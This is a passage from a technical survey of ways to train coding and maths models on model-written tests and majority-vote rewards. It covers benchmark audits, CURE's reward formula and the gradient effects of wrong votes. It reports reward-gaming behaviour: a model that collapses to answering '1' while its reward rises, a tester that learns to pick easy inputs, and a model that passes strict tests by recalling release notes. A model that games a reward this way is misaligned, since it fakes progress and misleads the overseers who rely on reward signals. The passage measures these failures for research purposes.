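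| GPT 5.6 sol | 54.00% | 61.33% | 86.00% | 23.33% |
| GLM 5.3 | 43.00% | 50.33% | 86.33% | 11.33% |

Even for the best model, fewer than half of the test suites that fit the reference judged every program in the panel correctly. GLM 5.3's tests rejected the most faulty programs, but they also rejected about half of the valid alternatives. A training loop that rewarded tests only for making programs fail would reward both kinds of rejection.

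A smaller experiment shows how often a test suite that fits the reference is too strict, which the columns for valid and invalid programs can't show because they include suites that did not fit it. Li and colleagues took 50 tasks and the best configuration from each of six model families, kept the submitted tests fixed, and added more programs to the panels. On average, 49.33% of the suites fitted the reference, and 38.10% still accepted every valid program after five more were added. So about 23% of the suites that fitted the reference failed to accept at least one of five other correct programs. Adding five invalid programs instead reduced the share from 49.33% to 30.49%, so about 38% of the suites that fitted the reference failed to reject at least one of them.

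Some of the missed faults were simple. A test suite for comparing poker hands never compared a straight with a low ace to three of a kind, so it passed a program that misread the straight. A suite for a bracket parser checked how many groups the program returned but not which ones. Two experts examined 286 failed attempts and attributed half to faulty checks like those in the parser suite, about a third to untested behaviour, and the rest to errors in running the tests.

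Li and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't need a reference solution to write the tests. Several agents each write a test suite and a fix for the same task. The system runs every suite on the other agents' fixes, and a reviewer compares the tests with the written requirements without seeing the fixes. The agents then use the results to correct their work. With three agents running GPT 5.6 sol, this raised full success from 21.00% to 27.67%. The share of valid alternatives accepted rose from 58.08% to 64.25%, while the share of invalid programs rejected fell from 87.27% to 85.33%. Generating three suites and submitting one at random had gained less than a point over generating one. The experiment did not separate the effect of the other agents' fixes from that of the reviewer.

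TestPrism's labels still depend on trusted tests. If a task's original tests are too strict, the benchmark will label some legal programs as invalid and reward generated tests for rejecting them. Two experts screened the original tests for excessive strictness and dropped tasks they could not agree on.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

Human-written tests for repository work are often too strict. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug fixes and feature requests from Python projects, each graded by tests that accompanied the change the maintainers merged. It is a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, and three software engineers reviewed each problem.

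OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and therefore rejected correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

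One task is to add type hints to the diagrams that a tool draws of Python code. The maintainers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A solution that draws the right diagrams without a function of that name fails before any test runs. In another task, the merged change fixed three problems with a mathematical function but the task description mentioned only one, so a program that did exactly what was described could still fail.

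The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audited problems were the hard ones and unfair tests are one reason a problem is hard. It amounts to about 82 problems. Even if the 362 unaudited problems had no faults, about 16% of the benchmark would be affected.

When used for training, overly strict tests can also reward a model for remembering the reference. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

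### Writing expected outputs from a description

If a loop has neither a trusted program nor trusted tests, the expected outputs have to come from a model's reading of the task. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for Qwen3.5-9B. The model wrote five tests from a problem description alone, without code or examples. The evaluation covered 142 problems. Each had a set of wrong programs and at least five accepted solutions, whose agreed output served as the right answer.

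Five tests were requested per problem, and only 28.59% of those tests overall were fully correct. Some of the others were missing or had invalid inputs. When the input was valid, the expected output was right about 38% of the time.

Liang and colleagues then asked how much these errors reduced the suites' ability to catch wrong programs. For each suite, they counted the wrong programs that its inputs would expose if every expected output were right, and the wrong programs that its fully correct tests caught. The *oracle conversion* efficiency is the second count divided by the first, with each count summed over all problems. Suppose that one test's input can expose programs a and b, and another's can expose b and c. If only the first test has the right output, the suite catches two of the three programs it could have caught.

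They trained the model with GRPO on 506 other problems, using the accepted solutions and wrong programs to calculate rewards. The full reward gave credit for correct tests, wrong programs caught, and inputs that would have caught wrong programs if the expected output had been right. A simpler version gave no credit for exposing wrong programs. The results below for trained models are averages over three runs.

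| Qwen3.5-9B | Correct tests | Wrong programs the inputs could expose | Wrong programs caught | Oracle conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.59% | 24.06% | 12.23% | 49.70% |
| Simpler reward, 50 steps | 47.04% | 21.60% | 14.36% | 65.89% |
| Full reward, 50 steps | 40.66% | 24.43% | 13.67% | 55.73% |
| Full reward, 75 steps | 42.54% | 25.27% | 14.15% | 56.51% |

Before training, the model's tests miss about half of the faults that their inputs could have exposed, because their expected outputs are wrong. Code-A1's validation step recovers that half by correcting the outputs. Without such a step, the harm could be greater than these figures suggest, because the figures leave out incorrect tests, while a real training loop would use those tests to penalize correct programs.

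Training made many more of the tests correct, but the share of wrong programs caught rose by only about two percentage points. The simpler reward produced the most correct tests, but the test inputs could expose fewer wrong programs than before training, apparently because the model had learned to choose easier inputs.

To check this, Liang and colleagues froze the inputs that each trained model had chosen and had the other models predict the outputs. They compared a model trained on the simpler reward with one whose reward also gave credit for catching wrong programs. Accuracy was 3.8 points lower on the inputs chosen by the second model, but on identical inputs it predicted outputs slightly better than the first. It looked less accurate overall because it chose harder cases. A rising share of correct tests is therefore weak evidence that a tester has become better at predicting outputs.

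Larger models may have much less trouble with this. Qwen3.6-27B wrote correct tests 44.93% of the time, and a service labelled GPT-5.6-sol did so 76.20% of the time, with a conversion efficiency of 95.80%. Liang and colleagues accessed that service through a third party and could not confirm which model it used. If the label is accurate, a strong model's predicted outputs could be good enough to replace many reference outputs on such problems.

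The study left out problems with more than one valid output, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell which outputs a description permits. Its training also relied on trusted solutions throughout.

### When an existing program defines the task

In program reproduction, an agent receives a working program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The existing program is the specification, so a faithful copy reproduces even a spelling mistake in an error message. A test that the existing program fails is therefore invalid, and a new program that gives different results on a valid test is wrong.

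*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) built 1,648 training environments from public repositories in C, C++, Go and Rust. An agent compiles each program, and other agents write tests for different parts of it. The pipeline flags tests that fail on the compiled program, give inconsistent results across repeated runs, pass on a dummy program, or check too little. The agents repair what they can, and only tests that pass every check are kept.

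The dummy program is necessary because the reference shows whether the tests are valid but gives little indication of how well they distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that passing a finite set of tests shows agreement on those inputs, not complete equivalence.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on recorded attempts in these environments raised the share of tests it passed on ProgramBench, a benchmark of such tasks, from 34.87% to 42.84%. A workflow that separated analysis, programming and review raised the original model's score more, to 55.71%. The fine-tuned model scored 56.25% with the same workflow, only about half a point higher.

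The domains differ in what they offer as a reference:

| Domain | Available reference | What a check against it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Short exercises with solutions | A trusted program | Whether a test is valid, if only one output is acceptable |
| New hardware from a description | A silver reference | Only that two model-written programs disagree |
| Hardware from an existing C or C++ program | Hardware compiled from that program | Whether a new design matches the program |
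| Bug fixes and features in repositories | The merged change, one of many correct answers | Whether a test fits that change, but not whether it accepts other correct ones |
| Program reproduction | The program to be copied | Whether a test is valid, by definition |

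## CURE, which keeps trusted tests but drops reference solutions

Trusted tests can do part of a reference solution's work. They give the right output for only a few inputs, but that is often enough to show which sampled programs are correct, and those programs can then check new tests on other inputs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea in CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and tests. (They are a different team from the one behind Code-A1.)

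The CURE paper describes the method as working "without any ground-truth code as supervision". That is accurate, but CURE still relies on labels, because every training problem comes with trusted tests. Liang and colleagues, who pointed out PyTester's hidden dependence on reference programs, make a similar point about CURE.

### What the trusted tests decide

For each problem, the model samples 16 programs and 16 tests. It writes each test from the problem description alone, and is prompted to choose an input that it can handle reliably and work out the output step by step. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of the pieces' first elements when an array is cut into three consecutive pieces. The trained 14B model chose the array [2, 3, 4, 1], listed the three ways to cut it and found that the smallest sum is 6. Solving one short array by hand is much easier than writing a program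 for arrays of any length, so a model may be able to write valid tests for problems that it can't solve.

The loop runs every program on the generated tests and on the trusted tests, whose results form the last columns of the passing matrix. The coder's reward is the number of trusted tests its program passes. A program is labeled correct only if it passes all the trusted tests, and the tester's reward depends on these labels.

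Generated tests therefore have no direct effect on the coder's reward in CURE, unlike in Code-A1, where they grade the coder's programs. CURE's tester affects the coder only because the two roles share parameters. CURE's main training runs can't show whether generated tests are good enough to replace trusted ones as a source of reward.

Trusted tests are also less flexible than a reference solution, which can check a new test on any input. CURE can check a new test only if at least one sampled program passes all the trusted tests. If each sample has a 2% chance of being correct, there is a 72% chance that 16 samples will include no correct program.

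Dropping the reference solution may not save much work on new problems, since someone still has to produce the trusted outputs. *CodeScaler* (2026), which proposes a different way to reward code, notes that complete, challenging tests are hard to build for machine-written problems because those problems lack known solutions.

### When generated tests rank programs correctly

CURE derives the tester's reward from an analysis of best-of-N selection, a way to use generated tests after training. The model samples several programs, runs them all on the generated tests, and submits the one that passes the most. This works if correct programs tend to pass more tests than wrong ones.

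The analysis uses three probabilities:

- p_u is the chance that a generated test is valid.
- p_01 is the chance that a wrong program passes a valid test.
- p_00 is the chance that a wrong program passes an invalid test.

In the subscripts, the first digit describes the program and the second describes the test, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Wang and colleagues assume that a correct program passes every valid test and fails every invalid one, which is true if each input has only one right output. The pass rates are then:

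correct program = p_u

wrong program = p_u × p_01 + (1 − p_u) × p_00

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the gap, which they call μ (mu):

μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

The first term is the chance that a test is valid and the wrong program fails it. The second is the chance that a test is invalid and the wrong program passes it. As the number of tests grows, the chance that the correct program scores higher than the wrong one approaches 100% if μ is positive and zero if μ is negative.

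| p_u | p_01 | p_00 | Correct program's pass rate | Wrong program's pass rate | μ | Correct program ahead after 1 test | After 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 42% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 10% | 2% |

In the second case, extra tests make the ranking worse, because each one is more likely to favor the wrong program than the correct one.

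Wang and colleagues also prove that when μ is positive, the correct program wins with probability at least about 1 − e^(−μ²m/8), where m is the number of tests. This bound is very loose. In the first case, it guarantees only 25% with 16 tests, and it takes more than 250 tests to guarantee 99%.

A tester can be wrong most of the time and still rank programs correctly. With p_u at 0.2 and p_01 at 0.5, μ is positive as long as p_00 is below 0.125. A wrong expected output does little harm if wrong programs rarely return it, which is likely when the output is a long list or a large number.

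The method tolerates far fewer invalid tests on yes-or-no problems, which Wang and colleagues mention as a case where it can fail. Suppose a wrong program gives the wrong answer on a share e of the tested inputs. With only two possible answers, it fails the valid tests on those inputs and passes the invalid ones, so p_01 is 1 − e and p_00 is e. The formula then reduces to μ = e(2p_u − 1), which is positive only if more than half the tests are valid. The second row of the table shows such a problem with e = 0.5.

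### What shared errors do to the condition

The proof assumes that the tests are independent and that the same three probabilities apply to each. A shared error breaks the independence assumption, because the same misreading can appear in every test that depends on it.

In the earlier rounding task, suppose the tester writes 16 tests. Twelve use ordinary inputs such as 1.2 and are valid, while four use halves and wrongly expect the nearest even number. The correct program passes 12 tests, and the faulty program built on `round` passes all 16. Here p_u is 0.75, but p_01 and p_00 are both 1, so μ is −0.25. The faulty program scores higher even though three quarters of the tests are valid, and more tests from the same model would widen the gap.

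An average over many problems can hide such cases. If μ is positive on 80% of problems and negative on the other 20%, then with enough tests the correct program beats the wrong one on about 80% of problems, and adding more tests doesn't raise that share.

Even when μ is positive, correlated tests carry less information than independent ones. Nunez and Najafirad estimate that k tests with an average correlation of ρ are worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent tests. With an average correlation of 0.2, 16 tests are worth about 4 independent ones. Their system, CoVer, therefore removes tests that have the same input or the same pattern of passes and failures as another test.

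CURE adopts its selection method from *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025). In that paper, judging HumanEval+ programs by many tests from an 8B tester instead of a single test raised accuracy from 69.64% to 80.46%, mainly because the tests rejected fewer correct programs. However, the share of wrong programs accepted also rose, from 11.17% to 16.48%. Errors shared among the tests could explain this rise, although the way the tests were combined would also affect it.

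### How CURE rewards a test

To score a test, CURE replaces each probability in μ with an estimate from the passing matrix. The estimate of p_u is 1 if every correct program passes the test and 0 if any correct program fails it. The estimates of p_01 and p_00 are both the share of wrong programs that pass. Multiplying the result by the number of wrong programs gives a simple rule:

- If every correct program passes, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail.
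- If any correct program fails, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass.

With two correct and two wrong programs, the rewards are:

| Outcome of the test | Reward as described | Reward as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct programs pass, both wrong ones fail | 2 | 0 |
| Both correct programs pass, one wrong one fails | 1 | −1 |
| All four pass | 0 | −2 |
| All four fail | 0 | 0 |
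| A correct program fails, both wrong ones pass | −2 | −2 |

The table includes the last column because the paper's formula does not match its explanation. The formula contains a product over all the sampled programs, which is zero whenever any program is wrong, so no test can earn a positive reward. The derivation in Appendix A has the same product. The surrounding text describes the rule above, which requires a product over only the correct programs. The printed version is almost certainly a notation error, because it would reward an impossible test as highly as a perfect one, yet the accuracy of CURE's tests rose sharply during training.

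Under CURE's intended rule, a test that every sampled program fails gets no reward if at least one of those programs is correct. Code-A1 without its reference solution would give the same test the maximum reward. If every sampled program is wrong, the condition that all correct programs pass is met automatically, so CURE would also give an impossible test the maximum reward unless its training loop skips such problems.

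Weak trusted tests can also distort the reward. If one of the two wrong programs has a bug that the trusted tests miss, like the earlier program that returned duplicate triples, CURE counts three programs as correct and one as wrong. A perfect test catches the hidden bug and so fails a program labelled correct, which drops the test's reward from 2 to 0. A weaker test that catches only the other wrong program earns 1, so one mislabelled program is enough for training to favor the weaker test.

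Wang and colleagues compared CURE's reward with a simpler one that gives a test 1 if all the correct programs pass it and 0 otherwise. After 100 training steps with a 14B model, the simpler reward left p_01 at 42.2% and p_00 at 14.7%, while CURE's reward brought them down to 36.5% and 9.1%. For a tester whose tests are valid 70% of the time, that difference would raise μ from 0.36 to 0.42.

Nunez and Najafirad object to CURE's all-or-nothing labels. Early in training, almost no program passes every trusted test, so the labels barely distinguish one program from another. CoVer instead uses the share of trusted tests each program passes. When they switched CoVer to all-or-nothing labels in the 7B model, its average score fell by 1.19 points.

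### Results

Wang and colleagues used 4,500 of the easier problems from CodeContests, a collection of competition tasks, for training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 350 steps, and Qwen3-4B, a newer model that reasons at length before answering, for 50. The table shows averages before and after training over five benchmarks (LiveBench, MBPP, LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and CodeForces). Best of 16 means choosing one of 16 programs using 16 tests written by the same model.

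| Model | Valid tests | pass@1 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 27.3% → 60.0% | 30.2% → 34.5% | 36.5% → 45.8% |
| 14B | 40.2% → 82.9% | 35.8% → 42.1% | 45.2% → 53.8% |
| 4B, long reasoning | 52.4% → 78.5% | 63.4% → 64.9% | 69.0% → 70.8% |

Across the 7B and 14B models, the average gains are 5.3 percentage points in pass@1, 9.0 in best-of-16 selection and 37.8 in test validity. Wang and colleagues did need solutions to measure validity. They used the known ones for CodeContests and MBPP, and for the other benchmarks they used programs that a larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote and that passed all the trusted tests.

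After training, the models' tests were much more useful for choosing among programs. With the 7B model, selecting from 16 programs improved the score over a single program by 6.3 points before training and 11.3 points after. The trained 4B model's tests also worked on programs by other models. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs, selecting with the 4B model's tests gave an average accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 48.3% with GPT-4o-mini's own tests.

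Most of CURE's improvement in programming may have come from the trusted tests alone. Nunez and Najafirad trained the same 7B model on a similar set of 4,500 problems with the coder's reward and no tester. It reached a pass@1 of 33.5%, about three quarters of the way from the untrained model's 30.2% to CURE's 34.5%. The remaining one-point gap is weak evidence that learning to write tests makes a model better at writing programs, because the two papers' evaluation sets differ slightly and two separate training runs of CoVer at 7B differed by 0.6 points. CoVer itself reached 35.9%, which is stronger evidence, but its tester's reward also relies on trusted tests.

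### The trained tester as a source of reward

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the trusted tests with tests written by the trained 4B model and used these to reward Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 150 steps. The 14B model's pass@1, test validity and best-of-16 selection improved about as much as they did with trusted tests. Wang and colleagues call this label-free reinforcement learning. The abstract of the conference version of *CURE* describes the trained model as an effective source of reward "even in the absence of any labeled supervision".

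Training the 14B model needed no labels beyond the trusted tests used to train the 4B tester. That earlier training had raised the tester's share of valid tests from 52.4% to 78.5%. The experiment suggests that labels for one set of problems can produce a tester that is reusable in later training. This would be valuable if it held for new problems, but the paper does not say whether the 14B model and the tester trained on different problems.

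The 4B tester was also much better at coding than the 14B model it rewarded. Before any CURE training, the tester's average pass@1 was 63.4%, compared with 35.8% for the 14B model. The 14B model could have been learning from a stronger model's knowledge of the right answers, which a model that grades itself doesn't have. Rewarding the 14B model with tests from Qwen3-4B before CURE training would have been a useful control. If that had worked equally well, the tester's strength would explain the result and CURE's training would have contributed little.

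The result is plausible even though about a fifth of the tester's tests were probably invalid, because reinforcement learning can still work when some rewards are wrong. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP while deliberately corrupting the test results. In their main experiment, they reversed every result for a whole group of programs with probability p. A reversal flips the sign of every GRPO advantage in the group, so the expected advantage is 1 − 2p times its normal size and keeps the correct sign if p is below 0.5. At noise rates up to 20%, the final score stayed within one point of the 89.0% reached with clean rewards, although the confidence interval at 20% includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

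Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so wrong rewards in one pass tended to cancel out those in another, but a tester that misreads a problem makes the same error every time. They also tried more realistic errors by having a language model predict whether each program would pass its tests instead of running them. The best score was 87.1% with a 30B judge and 70.4% with a 4B judge, compared with 90.0% when they ran the tests. Each score comes from a single run, and the judges differed in both how often they were wrong and what they got wrong.

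In a similar experiment in *ATGen*, Li and colleagues use their trained tester to reward a separate coder. The coder earns higher rewards during training than it does with UTGen, an earlier tester. But its programs may not be better, because easier tests would also raise the reward.

Wang and colleagues propose training CURE without any labelled data as future work. The loop would then have to identify correct programs using only the generated columns of the passing matrix. Nunez and Najafirad leave the same step open for CoVer. They suggest majority voting as one way to estimate correctness, but warn that it would have to deal with "coordinated hallucinations" between the coder and the tester.

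## Majority-vote rewards in mathematics and why wrong votes can cancel out

Majority voting, which Nunez and Najafirad suggest for CoVer, already has a record in mathematics, where answers are easy to compare. Two correct programs can look completely different, but two correct solutions to a competition problem usually end in the same number. (Functional majority voting carries the idea over to code by training on the outputs that most programs agree on.)

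### Training on the most frequent answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use test-time reinforcement learning to train models on problems without the correct answers. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and the most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO trains the model on 32 of the 64 solutions. Training takes a new vote each time it returns to a problem, so the pseudo-labels change as the model changes.

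"Test-time" means that the training problems are the benchmark's own test questions. The table shows how often a single answer was correct before and after training on two benchmarks, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and AIME 2024 (30 harder ones).

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7% → 73.0% | 7.7% → 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7% → 83.4% | 12.9% → 40.2% |
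| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.6% → 63.7% | 4.6% → 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.8% → 83.2% | 7.9% → 24.0% |

Training also made the majority votes more accurate. On MATH-500, the most frequent of 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct for 66.4% of problems before training and 85.2% after. A single answer from the trained model was more accurate than the majority vote before training.

Some of the gain probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones, so difficulty was not its main obstacle. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (word fragments), not far below the limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, its solutions averaged 624 tokens and its accuracy rose 45.4 points to 71.2%. Learning to finish a solution and state the answer clearly could explain part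 of that increase. On the hardest problems, the gain was 16.8 points.

Zuo and colleagues also ask why training works when many votes are wrong. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority votes were initially right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so most of them differed from the wrong pseudo-label and correctly earned a reward of 0. If the correct answer to a problem is 4 and eight solutions end in 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the pseudo-label is 3. Both 3s wrongly earn 1 and the 4 wrongly earns 0, but the other five rewards are right.

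This effect, which Zuo and colleagues call "Lucky Hit", explains less than the 92% suggests. The model solved AIME problems only about 13% of the time, so giving every solution a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, but the model would have learned nothing. In the example, GRPO would still push the model towards the wrong answer, 3, and away from the correct one.

### Collapse into a single answer

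In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried the same reward with separate problems for training and testing. At each training step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. They used three training sets and compared each run with one that rewarded correct answers.

Training with majority-vote rewards and training with correct answers gave similar accuracy on held-out competition problems when the training set was 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset or 919 older AIME problems. On the third, more difficult set, 17,398 problems collected for DAPO, accuracy with majority-vote rewards at first rose about as fast as with correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the run with correct answers kept improving. After 1,200 steps, the model trained on majority votes responded to every problem with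 incoherent text and the final answer 1.

Always answering 1 earns the maximum reward, because every vote is then unanimous. The average reward jumped when accuracy collapsed, so someone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. When accuracy peaked, the model had seen between 6,400 and 9,600 problems, about half the set, so the decline didn't depend on repeated problems. Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on the DAPO problems.

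Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on a labelled 1% of the DAPO problems. They also tried fixing the pseudo-labels in advance, using votes from the untrained model. This kept training stable with similar accuracy, presumably because a model that always answers 1 gets no reward on a problem whose fixed label is 7. Without using any correct answers, they also selected the third of the problems on which the untrained model's answers agreed most. Training on these for three passes did not collapse, and it reached about the same accuracy as training on the full set with correct answers.

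Small training sets also seem to be safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its votes soon became almost unanimous. That left almost no training signal, so the model largely stopped changing before it could collapse.

### The objection that a vote adds no information

A majority vote returns the answer the model already prefers. If a model gives a particular wrong answer half of the time and the right one 30% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always choose the wrong one, and training on it will make the mistake more frequent. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compare a broad range of rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence, and argue that all of them sharpen the model's initial preferences. This helps if the preferred answers are usually correct and does harm if they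 aren't. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every such reward, though at different times.

Drawing more samples makes a majority vote more reliable only if the model's most likely answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates votes that are wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong from votes that are wrong by chance. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote of 15 samples is wrong 21% of the time, and a vote of 63 is wrong only about 5% of the time. If the model picks the right answer 40% of the time, going from 15 samples to 63 raises the vote's error rate from 79% to about 95%.

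This argument treats each problem separately, which makes it hard to explain how training on some problems can correct votes on others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes for 20 steps and tested it on 134 hard problems outside the training set. The untrained model's vote was wrong on 66 of them. After training, the vote was right on 13 of those 66 (19.7%), whereas only 7.3% of wrong votes became right when comparing two halves of the samples from one model. Training turned the vote from right to wrong on only 3 of the other 68 problems.

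### Shrinkage and misdirection

For each problem, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, a direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. It adds up the gradients in a batch and makes one update. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, but many wrong labels can do harm if they push the parameters in the same direction.

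Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes with the one that correct answers would have produced from the same solutions:

vote update = (1 − β) × correct update + E

The number β (beta) is the *shrinkage*, the part of the correct update that the votes fail to deliver. As long as it is below 1, it acts like a smaller step in the right direction. E is the *misdirection*, the part of the vote update at right angles to the correct one. If R is the length of E divided by the length of the correct update, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is:

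cosine = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The size of the misdirection is:

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

- B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε (epsilon) is the share with a wrong vote.
- s_e is the typical length of the sideways error that a wrong vote adds, and s_g is the typical length of a correct ("gold") gradient.
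- ρ_e (rho) is the average alignment between the errors of different problems, and ρ_g is the average alignment between correct gradients. Unrelated directions have an alignment of 0, and identical ones have an alignment of 1.

The formula follows from how vectors add. The length of a sum of B unrelated vectors grows only with the square root of B, because they partly cancel, while the sum of vectors that share a direction eventually grows in proportion to B. Correct gradients share a direction because what helps with one mathematics problem tends to help with others. If the errors from wrong votes don't share a direction, their sum becomes small relative to the sum of the correct gradients as the batch grows.

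Suppose that 40% of the votes in a batch of 256 problems are wrong, errors and correct gradients have equal lengths, there is no shrinkage, and ρ_g is 0.02. The denominator of R² is then 1 + 255 × 0.02 = 6.1. If the errors are unaligned, R² is 0.4 / 6.1 = 0.066 and the cosine is about 0.97. If the errors are also aligned at 0.02, R² is 0.4 × 3.03 / 6.1 = 0.199 and the cosine is about 0.91.

| Problems in the batch | Cosine, errors unaligned | Cosine, errors aligned at 0.02 |
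|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 256 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 2,560 | 0.996 | 0.93 |

With unaligned errors, the cosine approaches 1 as the batch grows, even though 40% of the votes are still wrong. It never gets above 0.93 when the errors are aligned, and at 256 problems each update then moves the model sideways by 45% of the length of the correct update. These sideways movements add up if the same mistake persists from one step to the next.

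### Measurements on five models

To find out which case applies, Wilson and colleagues recorded a compressed gradient for every solution, which let them calculate the update under any reward from the same solutions. Even two correct updates differ if they come from different problems, so they split the problems into halves and used the agreement between the two halves' correct updates as a benchmark. The last column estimates the cosine in a very large batch, with the noise from the choice of problems removed. Estimates slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.

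| Model | Two correct updates | Vote and correct updates | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

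Gradients from majority votes and from correct answers pointed in nearly the same direction on all five models. The evidence is much stronger for the Qwen models than for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose interval includes 0.93, the value from the aligned example. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the correct gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems where the vote was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors' alignment was below 0.0005, about the same as for a purely random reward.

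The main comparison leaves out problems on which all the solutions were right or all were wrong, because rewards based on the correct answers provide no gradient there. Rewards based on votes still can, and the vote is always wrong when every solution is wrong. Including these problems for Qwen3-4B-Base raised R from 0.43 to 0.75, but the corrected cosine was still 0.985. The added errors were therefore large but had little direction in common.

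Another experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base shows how much the pattern of errors matters. Wilson and colleagues started with correct rewards and reversed some of them, either at random or by a rule. The rule reversed the rewards of the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, so it favored short solutions on every problem.

| Share of rewards reversed | Corrected cosine, at random | Corrected cosine, by the rule |
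|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random reversals did not change the update's direction. As with the reversed test results of Plesner and colleagues, they only shrink the expected update, to 40% of its length when 30% of the rewards are reversed. (The 1.04 is too noisy for a reliable interval.) When the rule reversed the same share, the update's cosine with the correct update was slightly negative. This requires β to be above 1, which means the errors more than cancelled the correct signal.

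The collapse that Shafayat and colleagues found ends in an extreme case of aligned errors, because once the model answers "1" to most problems, nearly every wrong vote rewards the same behavior.

### Where the agreement ends

Wilson and colleagues call the equivalence local because it holds for individual updates but not for whole training runs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with correct answers, using the same 256 problems at each step. The table shows the gain on MATH-500 over the untrained model after 20 steps, in percentage points.

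| Reward | Single answer | Most frequent of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +23.7 | +2.6 |
| Correct answers | +26.2 | +9.9 |

Votes provided 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. The usual objection is therefore partly right, because training on votes mostly made the model give its preferred answer more consistently, while training on correct answers did more to change which answer it preferred. Using 512 problems per step didn't close the gap in majority accuracy at step 10, which suggests that something other than misdirection within a batch caused it.

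One possible cause of collapse is a small error that persists between steps. Over nine steps, the errors had an average alignment of 0.03 with each other, compared with 0.40 for the correct updates, and they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The runs lasted only 26 steps, which is too short to show whether this accumulation leads to collapse. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when training returns to the same problems, and they recommend fresh, varied problems and votes from the current model. At step 20, votes from the untrained model were right almost as often as current votes (33% of problems versus 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for current votes. Fixed labels may therefore prevent collapse but slow learning.

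All these experiments used mathematics problems, and majority voting may work less well for code. A model that misreads "at most n" as "fewer than n", like the one Chauhan and colleagues trained, would make the same mistake in every task that uses the phrase. Those wrong votes would probably push training in the same direction, and a larger batch would not cancel them out. Wilson and colleagues likewise expect votes to do worst where misconceptions are widely shared.

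### CoRE and correct minorities

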